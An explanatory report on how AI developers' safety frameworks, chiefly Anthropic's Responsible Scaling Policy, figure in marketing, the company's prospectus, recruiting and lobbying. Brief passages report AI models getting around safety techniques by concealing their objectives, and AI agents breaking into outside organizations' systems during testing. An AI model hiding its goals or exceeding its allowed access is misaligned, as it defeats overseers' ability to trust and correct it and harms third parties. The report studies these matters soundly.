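# AI safety frameworks in marketing, recruiting and lobbying, compared with earlier industry safety programs

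## What safety frameworks are and why companies publicize them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous capabilities it is watching for in its models and the safeguards it says it will apply when a model reaches them. The developers that publish these policies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The policies address extreme harm, such as a model helping an amateur build a biological weapon; the developers deal with bias, misinformation and similar problems elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework.

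The companies also cite these documents to customers, investors, job candidates and legislators. Cigarette makers, chemical manufacturers and offshore oil companies once used their own safety programs in much the same way, and cited them when legislators proposed regulation. Outsiders can see little of a company's internal safety work and judge it largely by the company's own account. This report therefore examines what happens to a safety program when a company also uses it to persuade.

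### A capability threshold and its safeguard

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, drew up a general template in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a good policy covers limits (which observations would show that it is unsafe to build more capable models), protections (which safeguards would contain the danger), evaluation (how the developer will catch warning signs early), response (whether the developer is ready to pause) and accountability (how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its commitments).

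Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced, contains the clearest pairing of a threshold with a safeguard. The threshold, CBRN-3, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

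A model at CBRN-3 must have the ASL-3 safeguards. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale that Anthropic modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Under ASL-3, Anthropic must make the product withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against theft by non-state attackers.

Anthropic's staff first check whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one they tested in full. A model counts as notably more capable if its "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power, has risen fourfold, or if six months of improvements in techniques for drawing out a model's abilities have accumulated. The staff then run comprehensive tests on such a model and must show that it is well below the threshold. If they cannot, the company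 must act as though the model had crossed it.

Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers that screen what users type and what the model answers. In a post on its later revision of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. It therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution.

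Each framework began as a voluntary document that the company that wrote it could amend. In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) called the policy a "public commitment" but reserved the power to change it with board approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies. It also foresaw "a substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company introduces as a "living document", includes a changelog of nine versions in under three years.

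Anthropic adopted its RSP on September 19, 2023. OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, a group of developers also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and Anthropic says its RSP helps satisfy them. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, so a practice that began voluntarily is now partly required by law.

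### What Anthropic hoped publication would do

Anthropic has set out its "theory of change" for the RSP, or how it expected the policy to have an effect. The RSP was to be a "forcing function" that would make staff build certain safeguards faster, because they could not launch a model without them. It was also to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy the policy and companies would then compete to have stronger protections. These policies might become an industry standard or inform legislation.

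Anthropic also hoped the thresholds would create agreement about the dangers of AI models. When a model crossed a threshold, the company planned to apply its own safeguards, then use its test results to make the case to other companies and governments that they should act too. It expected the most advanced models to need safeguards that no company could manage alone, and it hoped that by then governments would see the danger and coordinate.

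The company wrote this account two and a half years later, in a post that also explained why it was loosening the policy, so it had reason to present its original aims in a good light. Still, its 2023 documents support the account on the main points. In the launch announcement, Anthropic used the phrase "race to the top" and hoped that the policy would offer "useful inspiration" to policymakers and other companies. That autumn, as the UK government prepared for an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it asked developers about their safety practices. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, one of its answers, Anthropic wrote that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies and that this "motivated the publication" of its own. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* traces those answers to a letter of October 5, 2023, about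 two weeks after the launch. Its chief executive then explained at the summit why the company had written the RSP, according to Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit (2023).

Publicity was therefore part of the design. A confidential framework could in principle work as a forcing function, but managers would find a public one harder to ignore. Rivals can copy a policy, and governments can use its thresholds, only if the company discloses them.

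When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it also addressed customers. In a passage written "from a business perspective", it assured them that the policy would not change current uses of Claude or interrupt its availability. It compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale.

By its own assessment, Anthropic got about half of what it wanted from the RSP. It credits the policy with pushing it to build the ASL-3 classifiers and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt "broadly similar frameworks". But the agreement about risk that it had hoped for mostly failed to appear, and federal action on safety moved slowly. The claim about its rivals deserves some caution. Anthropic says both adopted their frameworks "within a few months" of its own, which understates Google DeepMind's eight-month gap. In the meantime,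 METR had been advising several parties, and the British government had been asking companies for this kind of policy. The sequence is consistent with a race to the top, but also with every developer responding to the same outside pressure.

### Safety branding and the costly signal

Safety branding is the use of a company's or an industry's own safety program to win customers, staff, investors or political support. It can be honest, and it can give useful information to buyers who care about safety. But companies with poor programs have the same incentive to advertise them as companies with good ones, and can use the same words.

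Economists call a claim a costly signal when it is believable because making it falsely would be expensive. The usual example is a long warranty. A maker of shoddy washing machines could offer one but would lose money on repairs, so a long warranty gives buyers more reason to trust a machine than the word "reliable" on the box.

Suppose that a company gains *b* when outsiders believe it is careful, and that claiming to be careful costs a careful company *c* and a careless one *C*. The claim distinguishes careful companies from careless ones only when *c* < *b* < *C*, because then only careful companies gain by making it.

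For a safety framework, *C* is the hard part. A careless developer loses nothing when it publishes a strict policy. The loss comes later, if the developer breaks a promise, outsiders notice, and customers, staff or political goodwill are lost as a result. Its expected loss is roughly the chance of discovery multiplied by the size of that loss. If outsiders cannot inspect the company's compliance, the chance is small. If the company can rewrite the promise before it becomes a constraint, there may be no breach to discover.

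Advertising the framework raises both sides of that inequality. It raises *b* because more people believe the company, and it raises the loss from exposure because more people would feel deceived. It does not by itself change the chance of discovery, which depends on third-party verification, a check on compliance by someone the company does not control. METR wrote that adopting an RSP "should ideally be a strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would behave when it became dangerous to continue, and the accountability part of its template asks for ways that outsiders can verify compliance. On the arithmetic above, whether an RSP is a reliable signal depends on that verification.

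In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to stop scaling or delay releases whenever its models outran its safety measures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. This was the most expensive promise in the policy, and Anthropic told the UK government that it was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. A developer that halts training while rivals continue gives up revenue and position, so a promise to pause that a company would really keep comes close to a costly signal. However, the promise costs very little until a threshold is near, and the company can benefit from it for years before then.

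Publicizing a safety framework may make it harder for a company to break its promises, in which case the branding helps safety. Or it may let the company benefit from a reputation for safety it hasn't earned.

### The 2023 debate over responsible scaling

People who worked on AI risk argued over both readings in the weeks around the Bletchley summit of November 1 and 2, 2023. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content of the idea, defended publicity as a source of pressure. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he argued that a concrete public policy lets outsiders judge whether a developer's plans are adequate and gives them a focal point for demanding better. He thought it good for developers to claim in public that they were acting responsibly and "to be vulnerable to pushback when they can't defend that claim".

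Others on his side had closer ties to the company. Hubinger (2023), who worked at Anthropic, called good policies of this kind basically necessary as a first step in his post *RSPs are pauses done right*. Karnofsky (2023), who had spent months helping to get such policies adopted, disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Those ties do not make the argument wrong, but they show why outsiders might want a signal that does not depend on the word of people close to the company.

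Siméon Campos, who was then working on AI standards in European and international bodies, made the opposing case at greatest length, arguing that the framework let companies get away with "overselling while underdelivering". *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023) compares METR's template with ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, and finds that the template states no acceptable level of risk. Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the outside world. Campos asked whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand, since without a number nobody could later show that the company had been wrong.

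Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause". METR had suggested that a developer could keep scaling if it judged its rivals' conduct too dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its employees, its board and state authorities. Campos argued that this exception "kills commitments" because every company believes it is one of the good ones. Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of the clause. Campos also thought the name "responsible scaling" misled policymakers, because it implies that scaling will continue whatever the tests find, and he proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead.

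Control AI, a campaign group formed in October 2023, was more critical. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes the policies as "ostensibly cautious" and as leaving developers free to scale without limits. By its own account, the group kept an endorsement out of the summit's communiqué. Critics used the term "safety-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for a show of safety that stands in for the substance. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece, applies the term to the summit itself, and some commenters in the forum threads applied it to the scaling policies.

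The two camps disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Christiano granted that the word "responsible" might give a false sense of security. He wrote that approval by Anthropic's own board was "much better than nothing" but that independent oversight would be better. He also wrote that nobody had yet done the work on audits that outsiders would need before they could trust the company's security. He wanted regulation, and would have had "significant reservations" about the policies if he had thought they made it harder to get. METR edited its page the day after Campos's post because readers feared it was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation. The revised text rules that out "now or in the future".

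A commenter under Campos's post came closest to identifying the disagreement. The commenter argued that everyone accepted the existing policies were insufficient, but people disagreed about whether writing weak ones into law would make stronger laws easier or harder to pass later. Campos expected developers to push for the weak version and policymakers to accept it, since it promised safety without slowing progress. Christiano expected the policies to build momentum and give regulators working practices to start from.

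Both were forecasting. Of the three frameworks, only Anthropic's existed when they wrote, and no developer had yet reached a threshold that would require it to give anything up. Defenders kept telling Campos that companies would raise their ambitions over time, so he asked for an example from any industry where that had happened within five years. He could think of aviation himself, but there it had taken decades and a series of crashes.

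## Safety frameworks in sales to customers and investors

Customers and investors encounter responsible scaling policies in companies' sales material, although the people who debated these policies in 2023 mostly had regulators and rival developers in mind. In an early example, Anthropic assured readers of its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) announcement that the policy would not interrupt anyone's use of Claude. Safety frameworks have since become a routine part of product launches, and Anthropic has cited its concern for safety as a reason to buy its shares.

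### Launch posts, system cards and contracts

A developer that releases a new model usually publishes a short promotional launch post and a system card, a long technical document about how the model behaved in tests. Safety frameworks appear in both. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced the ASL-3 safeguards on the same day. Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser by itself, and told users that it was treating the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under the Preparedness Framework. In its launch post for Gemini 3, in November 2025, Google described the model as its most secure yet. It cited tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, a reduced tendency to flatter users, and better resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads.

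Prompt injection and the risks tested under Google's Frontier Safety Framework affect customers differently, though a reader could easily take protection against both as a single quality called safety. A bank that lets a model read incoming email has a direct interest in preventing prompt injection, and the bank's own engineers can test for it. The Frontier Safety Framework tests cover risks such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon. The bank has no practical way to check for that, and most victims of such a weapon would not be Google's customers.

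Anthropic also has a Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its practices for responsible development. In the August 2025 edition, Anthropic (2025) describes how it is meeting its voluntary commitments and lists the RSP first under risk assessment. It also asks the AI community and policymakers for feedback, so buyers are only part of the audience.

Some safety branding is less formal than a framework. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, called Anthropic's positions on safety and regulation part of its "brand identity" and noted that versions of one statement appear all over its website. Lansing quoted the version in Claude's constitution, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its models. Anthropic argues there that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety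 should be among those at the frontier. Whether or not Anthropic intends this, the argument implies that customers who pay for Claude make the world safer by helping to keep Anthropic at the frontier.

Claims about data security often come with a legal remedy or an independent check. In its terms for American schools, Anthropic promises that it "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". A school can't verify this directly because it can't watch Anthropic's training runs, but the promise is precise and contractual, so the school can sue if Anthropic breaks it. Business buyers of cloud software also commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accounting firm examines a supplier's controls over customer data.

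Claims about catastrophic risk rarely come with third-party verification or recourse for the customer. The current version of Anthropic's RSP provides for external review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and sets rules for selecting reviewers and for the access they get. This is a step toward third-party verification, but it gives customers no right to act if a review goes badly.

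It is not obvious why customers would pay for a safety framework, since most of the benefit goes to other people. Some may do so for ethical reasons, as with fair-trade coffee. Others may suppose that a company careful about bioweapons is also careful about customer data. That inference is reasonable but weak, because different teams do the two jobs and a company can be good at only one of them. The safeguards can also make the product worse for some buyers, such as a pharmaceutical researcher whose legitimate question is blocked by an ASL-3 biology classifier.

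### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus inside it is a sales document, but lawyers write it carefully because investors can sue over false statements. Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and its shares have since been listed.

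On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its legal form, a public benefit corporation, as "consistent with our commitment to" AI safety and responsibility. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A sceptical Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), counts 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in the prospectus and quotes the caveat "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

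In their letter to shareholders, the founders make the pitch more directly, calling Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization" founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the company also tells investors that it has trusted-access programs and strict guardrails against misuse, and that its approach differs from that of a typical company.

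Anthropic's 335-page filing has 93 pages of risk factors, the part of a prospectus in which a company lists what could go wrong, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. SpaceX, which went public in June, had 38 pages of them in a filing of more than 250. Several of Anthropic's risk factors concern the assumptions on which a safety framework depends. The company warns that its models could develop so quickly that it cannot put adequate safety measures in place. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Anthropic also acknowledges that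 new capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

These admissions matter for the RSP because test results decide when its safeguards apply. If the tests can miss a capability until customers already have the model, the safeguards may arrive late. Anthropic has been candid about weak tests elsewhere, including its ambiguous biology results. But its launch posts emphasize the safeguards, while the prospectus also includes several warnings about how they might fail. Much of that difference is due to the law, since a warning in a prospectus helps protect the company if the danger comes true.

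Anthropic also presents safety as a source of commercial risk. It says an accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring on sweeping regulation, hurting even careful companies. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its views on AI safety could provoke "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

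In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow the military every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute was over terms of use, which are separate from the RSP's capability thresholds, but both can put sales at risk. Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

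Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Such a delay is better evidence of sincerity than any statement of purpose, because a company that did not care about those concerns would have had no reason to accept it. Chief executive Dario Amodei has also written more generally that "at many points" Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its commercial lead to act in line with its mission.

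The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that this sometimes happens, "including at substantial cost", but finds the company deeply disappointing at other times. He is more critical of the S-1. He argues that Anthropic downplays both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also finds that the business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He says the company will accept outside evaluators even if rivals do not, but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does.

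Amodei sounded firmer on the day the shares listed, November 19, 2026. They opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 against an offer price of $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), in the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised $81.3 billion. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

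The new shareholders have little power to hold him to that, or to push him the other way. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The founders together hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. This protects the RSP from investors who might think it too expensive, but it also prevents investors who bought because of the RSP from voting to stop the company from weakening it. They can only sell their shares or, in some circumstances, sue.

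Anthropic's purchasing commitments create financial pressure that the voting structure does not remove. According to The Tech Portal, the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. A long pause would reduce the income it expects to use for these payments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. At the end of September it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the coming year's payments but only a small part of the total.

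### Whether buyers pay for safety

Anthropic is an obvious source of evidence because it is the developer most closely associated with safety and its sales have grown very fast. Over 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 in the previous year. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, so a group of customers who together spent $100 a year earlier was now spending around $900, after allowing for those who cut back or left.

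This is weak evidence that a reputation for safety increases sales. Anthropic had published its RSP and built its reputation well before that year began, and both barely changed during it, so they cannot easily explain a ninefold rise in spending by the same customers. Better models and more uses for them are more likely causes. Safety could still matter if corporate buyers first rule out suppliers they consider reckless and then choose among the rest on price and ability. In that case, Anthropic's reputation would bring in customers without letting it charge them more.

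The Pentagon dispute is closer to a test, since Anthropic publicly refused a powerful customer on principle. The company's reported figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.5 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Sales more than doubled in the quarter after the break with the government, so the refusal did not ruin the business. But the figures do not show whether other customers admired the refusal or just did not mind it, and nobody knows how fast sales would have grown without it.

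Growth slowed in the third quarter, and the explanations offered have little to do with principle. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', along with data-retention issues affecting one Anthropic model, Claude Fable, and possibly the season. The same quarter brought disclosures that AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organizations' systems during testing. Some customers may have reacted to those too, but because both companies had such incidents, a buyer who wanted to punish one would have gained little by moving to the other.

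Sales through large technology partners made up 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, a Reuters report in The Business Times on a draft of the prospectus. A company that gets Claude through a cloud provider it already uses may rely on its existing trust in that provider. Individuals probably respond more to the brand. Anthropic calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home press their employers to adopt it. A reputation for conscience could bring in business this way even if no purchasing department scored it.

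In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that rivals adopt a responsible practice when job candidates tell them it was the reason they chose Anthropic. He adds only that "sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers". He has every reason to say that customers reward safety, so his "sometimes" is worth taking at face value. To find out more, a researcher would need to observe how buyers choose between models of similar price and ability from companies with different safety records. The aggregate figures in a prospectus don't show this.

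### Warnings as advertising

Critics of the AI industry have long suspected that companies are boasting when they talk about danger, because a company that warns its product might end civilization is also telling customers and investors that the product is extremely powerful. The suspicion goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The decision attracted a great deal of attention, and OpenAI released the full model nine months later.

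Safety frameworks make it easier to suspect that warnings about AI also serve as marketing. When a developer announces that a model has reached a threshold, or may have, it also tells buyers that the model is very capable, and the safeguards reassure them that the developer has it under control. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology economy, told Reuters that AI differs from earlier technologies because the companies building it call it both world-changing and dangerous, whereas companies going public in the dotcom boom could promise "big, safe growth".

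At least one investor's early reaction fits the critics' view. Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, which has a stake in Anthropic, played down the warnings as a draft and in the same interview praised the company for its "unique set of disclosures". The offering also sold above its expected price range despite listing 93 pages of risks, so the warnings did not put buyers off.

But a prospectus is weak evidence of motive, because companies have a legal reason to warn about everything in it. Jay Ritter, a specialist in public offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Mowshowitz's reading also counts against the critics. If talk of extinction sold shares, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasize it, but he found that the company mentions existential risk briefly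 and treats misbehaving models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

Defenders can also point out that Anthropic expects its position on safety to attract political hostility, and that a company that only wanted to seem powerful could use benchmark scores, which are unlikely to prompt new laws. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Anthropic's employees have also spoken publicly about the risks. People can hold such a view sincerely and still benefit from expressing it.

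The motive also has no bearing on whether the warning is true. A drug company that advertises a painkiller as dangerously strong may be right about its strength. The better objection is to Anthropic's conclusion. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors' money for a race toward more autonomous systems even though it admitted that safety might not keep up. Anthropic answers that somebody will build these systems anyway. An investor can accept the danger and still reject that answer, because it also depends on Anthropic's presence making the race safer rather than faster.

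### When a safety claim becomes unlawful

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. It treats a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. Vague self-praise, which lawyers call puffery, is usually allowed because reasonable people do not rely on it.

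Any company can therefore probably say "we build AI responsibly" without legal risk. "We tested this model for biological risk before release" is a factual claim, and a company that had skipped the tests would be open to legal action. Data-security claims have already led to cases. In 2020 the FTC accused the video-calling company Zoom of misleading users about the strength of its encryption, and Zoom settled. A regulator can establish who holds an encryption key, but it would find it much harder to show that a developer had no reasonable basis for its judgment about a bioweapons threshold, particularly when the developer itself calls the evidence ambiguous.

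A developer might also argue that a false statement about its bioweapons policy would not matter to the purchase, because no customer chooses a chatbot for that policy. This defense is harder to make for a company that has told investors its reputation affects sales.

In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier. The investigation does not establish that any company deceived its customers, and it could end without a complaint. California goes further than the general law by prohibiting large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks.

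The Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue over a false or misleading statement in the registration statement if it was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They do not have to show that the company intended to mislead them. Under a separate rule, 10b-5, investors can also sue over statements made elsewhere, including speeches and press releases, but they must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Congress gave companies special protection from lawsuits over predictions, but that protection does not cover initial public offerings.

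Warnings to investors help a company only if they are accurate, so it cannot safely describe something that has already happened as merely possible. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet had referred them to earlier warnings about possible security problems when, according to the lawsuit, it already knew of a flaw that had exposed users' data. In the S-1, Anthropic cites its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, which reduces this risk.

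Safety claims can mislead investors, as the case of Massey Energy, an American coal producer, shows. A fire at one of its West Virginia mines killed two miners in January 2006. Over the following years, Massey's managers repeatedly told investors that safety came first, and cited a lost-time injury rate that compared well with the industry's. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners, and its share price fell.

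Investors led by a Massachusetts public pension fund sued, alleging that Massey had understated its injuries and hidden its mines' poor record with federal safety inspectors. Massey argued that its statements were too general for anyone to rely on. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that the statements, taken together, were more than a slogan. Massey had repeatedly used safety to reassure investors, had backed its claims with figures, and ran a business in which violations could shut down production. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey in 2011, later settled for $265 million before trial, so no jury decided whether the investors were right.

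In 2015 a jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor. It acquitted him of the more serious charges, which concerned false statements to investors and the SEC about the company's safety compliance.

An AI developer would come closest to Massey's position if it told investors after an accident that it had completed all the tests its framework required, while its own records showed that staff had skipped some. Such a claim would be specific and meant to reassure, and the records could prove it false. Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary is much harder to challenge, because it concerns future conduct and lets him judge what is necessary. To win a case over it, investors would need evidence that he did not mean it on the day of the listing, or that he already knew facts that made it misleading.

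## Safety frameworks in hiring and keeping staff

Unlike customers and shareholders, employees see some of a developer's safety work for themselves, and those who lose faith in the company can leave or speak out. Employees are hard to replace because few people know how to build frontier models and developers compete for them. Many of them worry about where the technology is heading, so a safety framework helps developers recruit them.

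### Safety as a reason to apply

Anthropic used safety to recruit staff before it had a safety framework. When it launched in 2021, the company directed people who wanted to combine safety research with scaling up models to its careers page. When it adopted the RSP two years later, an employee announced the policy on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. The post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy & Long-Term Benefit Trust*, opens with the employee saying they are delighted by the commitment. The forum's readers included many people Anthropic might want to hire, though the post was not a job advertisement.

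Amodei says that candidates' remarks about safety lead rivals to copy Anthropic, but only the companies know how often this happens. A candidate who turns down a rival may prefer to cite a principle rather than admit to a better offer.

Frameworks also create jobs. Anthropic committed in its first RSP to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, as the research organization GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The officer approves decisions about training and releasing models, reviews major contracts and receives reports of noncompliance. According to AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the role, and the company also advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to run its framework, at a salary of $555,000 plus equity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicized the vacancy and warned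 that the job would be stressful. OpenAI then hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic.

Creating a senior post costs more than putting a slogan on a careers page, and candidates can ask how much authority the post carries. Under the current RSP, the officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create the same danger anyway. Kaplan, as chief science officer, was judging the risks of models that the company's researchers had built under his scientific leadership.

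### Why people changed employers

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, a pledge separate from the Preparedness Framework. Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024 to continue the same kind of research.

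John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and gave a different account. He wanted to focus on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, but said OpenAI's leaders had supported such work. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months. Both men joined a competitor, so neither was a neutral judge of the two companies, but Leike's complaint was specific enough that OpenAI could have rebutted it with figures if it was wrong.

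The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that promotes its own software for tracking where people work. In 2025 it reported that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI.

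These numbers are weak evidence that a focus on safety keeps staff. Google DeepMind came within two points of Anthropic, though safety is much less central to its public image. SignalFire itself credited Anthropic's culture and the autonomy it gives researchers. Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, which is a reason to stay at any company.

### What employees can see

Employees make a company's promises more credible because they can notice when it breaks one. Anthropic has committed to giving unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to all staff with regular clearance. In the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days late. The staff running those evaluations would have known at once, though an outsider would almost certainly not have noticed.

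In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic wrote that the policy had given it a structured way to clarify its priorities, in line with its hope that the policy would be a "forcing function". An engineer who wants more time for a safeguard can point to a rule the company has already published.

Still, most employees see only their own part of the work. LinkedIn listed about 5,600 people at Anthropic in July 2026, so 200 would be less than 4% of them. Employees also own shares and usually believe in the company's work, so they may forgive lapses that would alarm an outsider.

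One Anthropic employee, who joined in 2021, has said publicly that they would quit if the company severely or willfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) or misled the public about it. Critics responded that such a rule has little force if the company can amend the policy first.

### Channels for reporting noncompliance

Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of the RSP anonymously, and promises to investigate the reports and protect those who make them from retaliation. When it published the procedure in December 2025, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer went to the company's president, who, like the officer, was a co-founder, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that supports employees who raise concerns and campaigns for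 companies to publish these procedures. Under the current RSP, staff can choose between recipients, at least one board member receives any report about the officer, and the board gets quarterly updates.

OpenAI published a general whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Its legal team handled the reports, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that the same team would have to defend the company against them. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so they could be dismissed and lose large future payouts. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, scored company policies against ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* gave OpenAI 3.56, Anthropic 2.44 and the standard 8.35.

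Both companies have improved their policies since then. In January 2026, OpenAI expanded its policy from three pages to 13 and listed violations of the Preparedness Framework among the safety concerns staff can report. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier developer, but also found that OpenAI had not explained how independent its compliance team was from lawyers and executives, or how an employee could appeal a decision.

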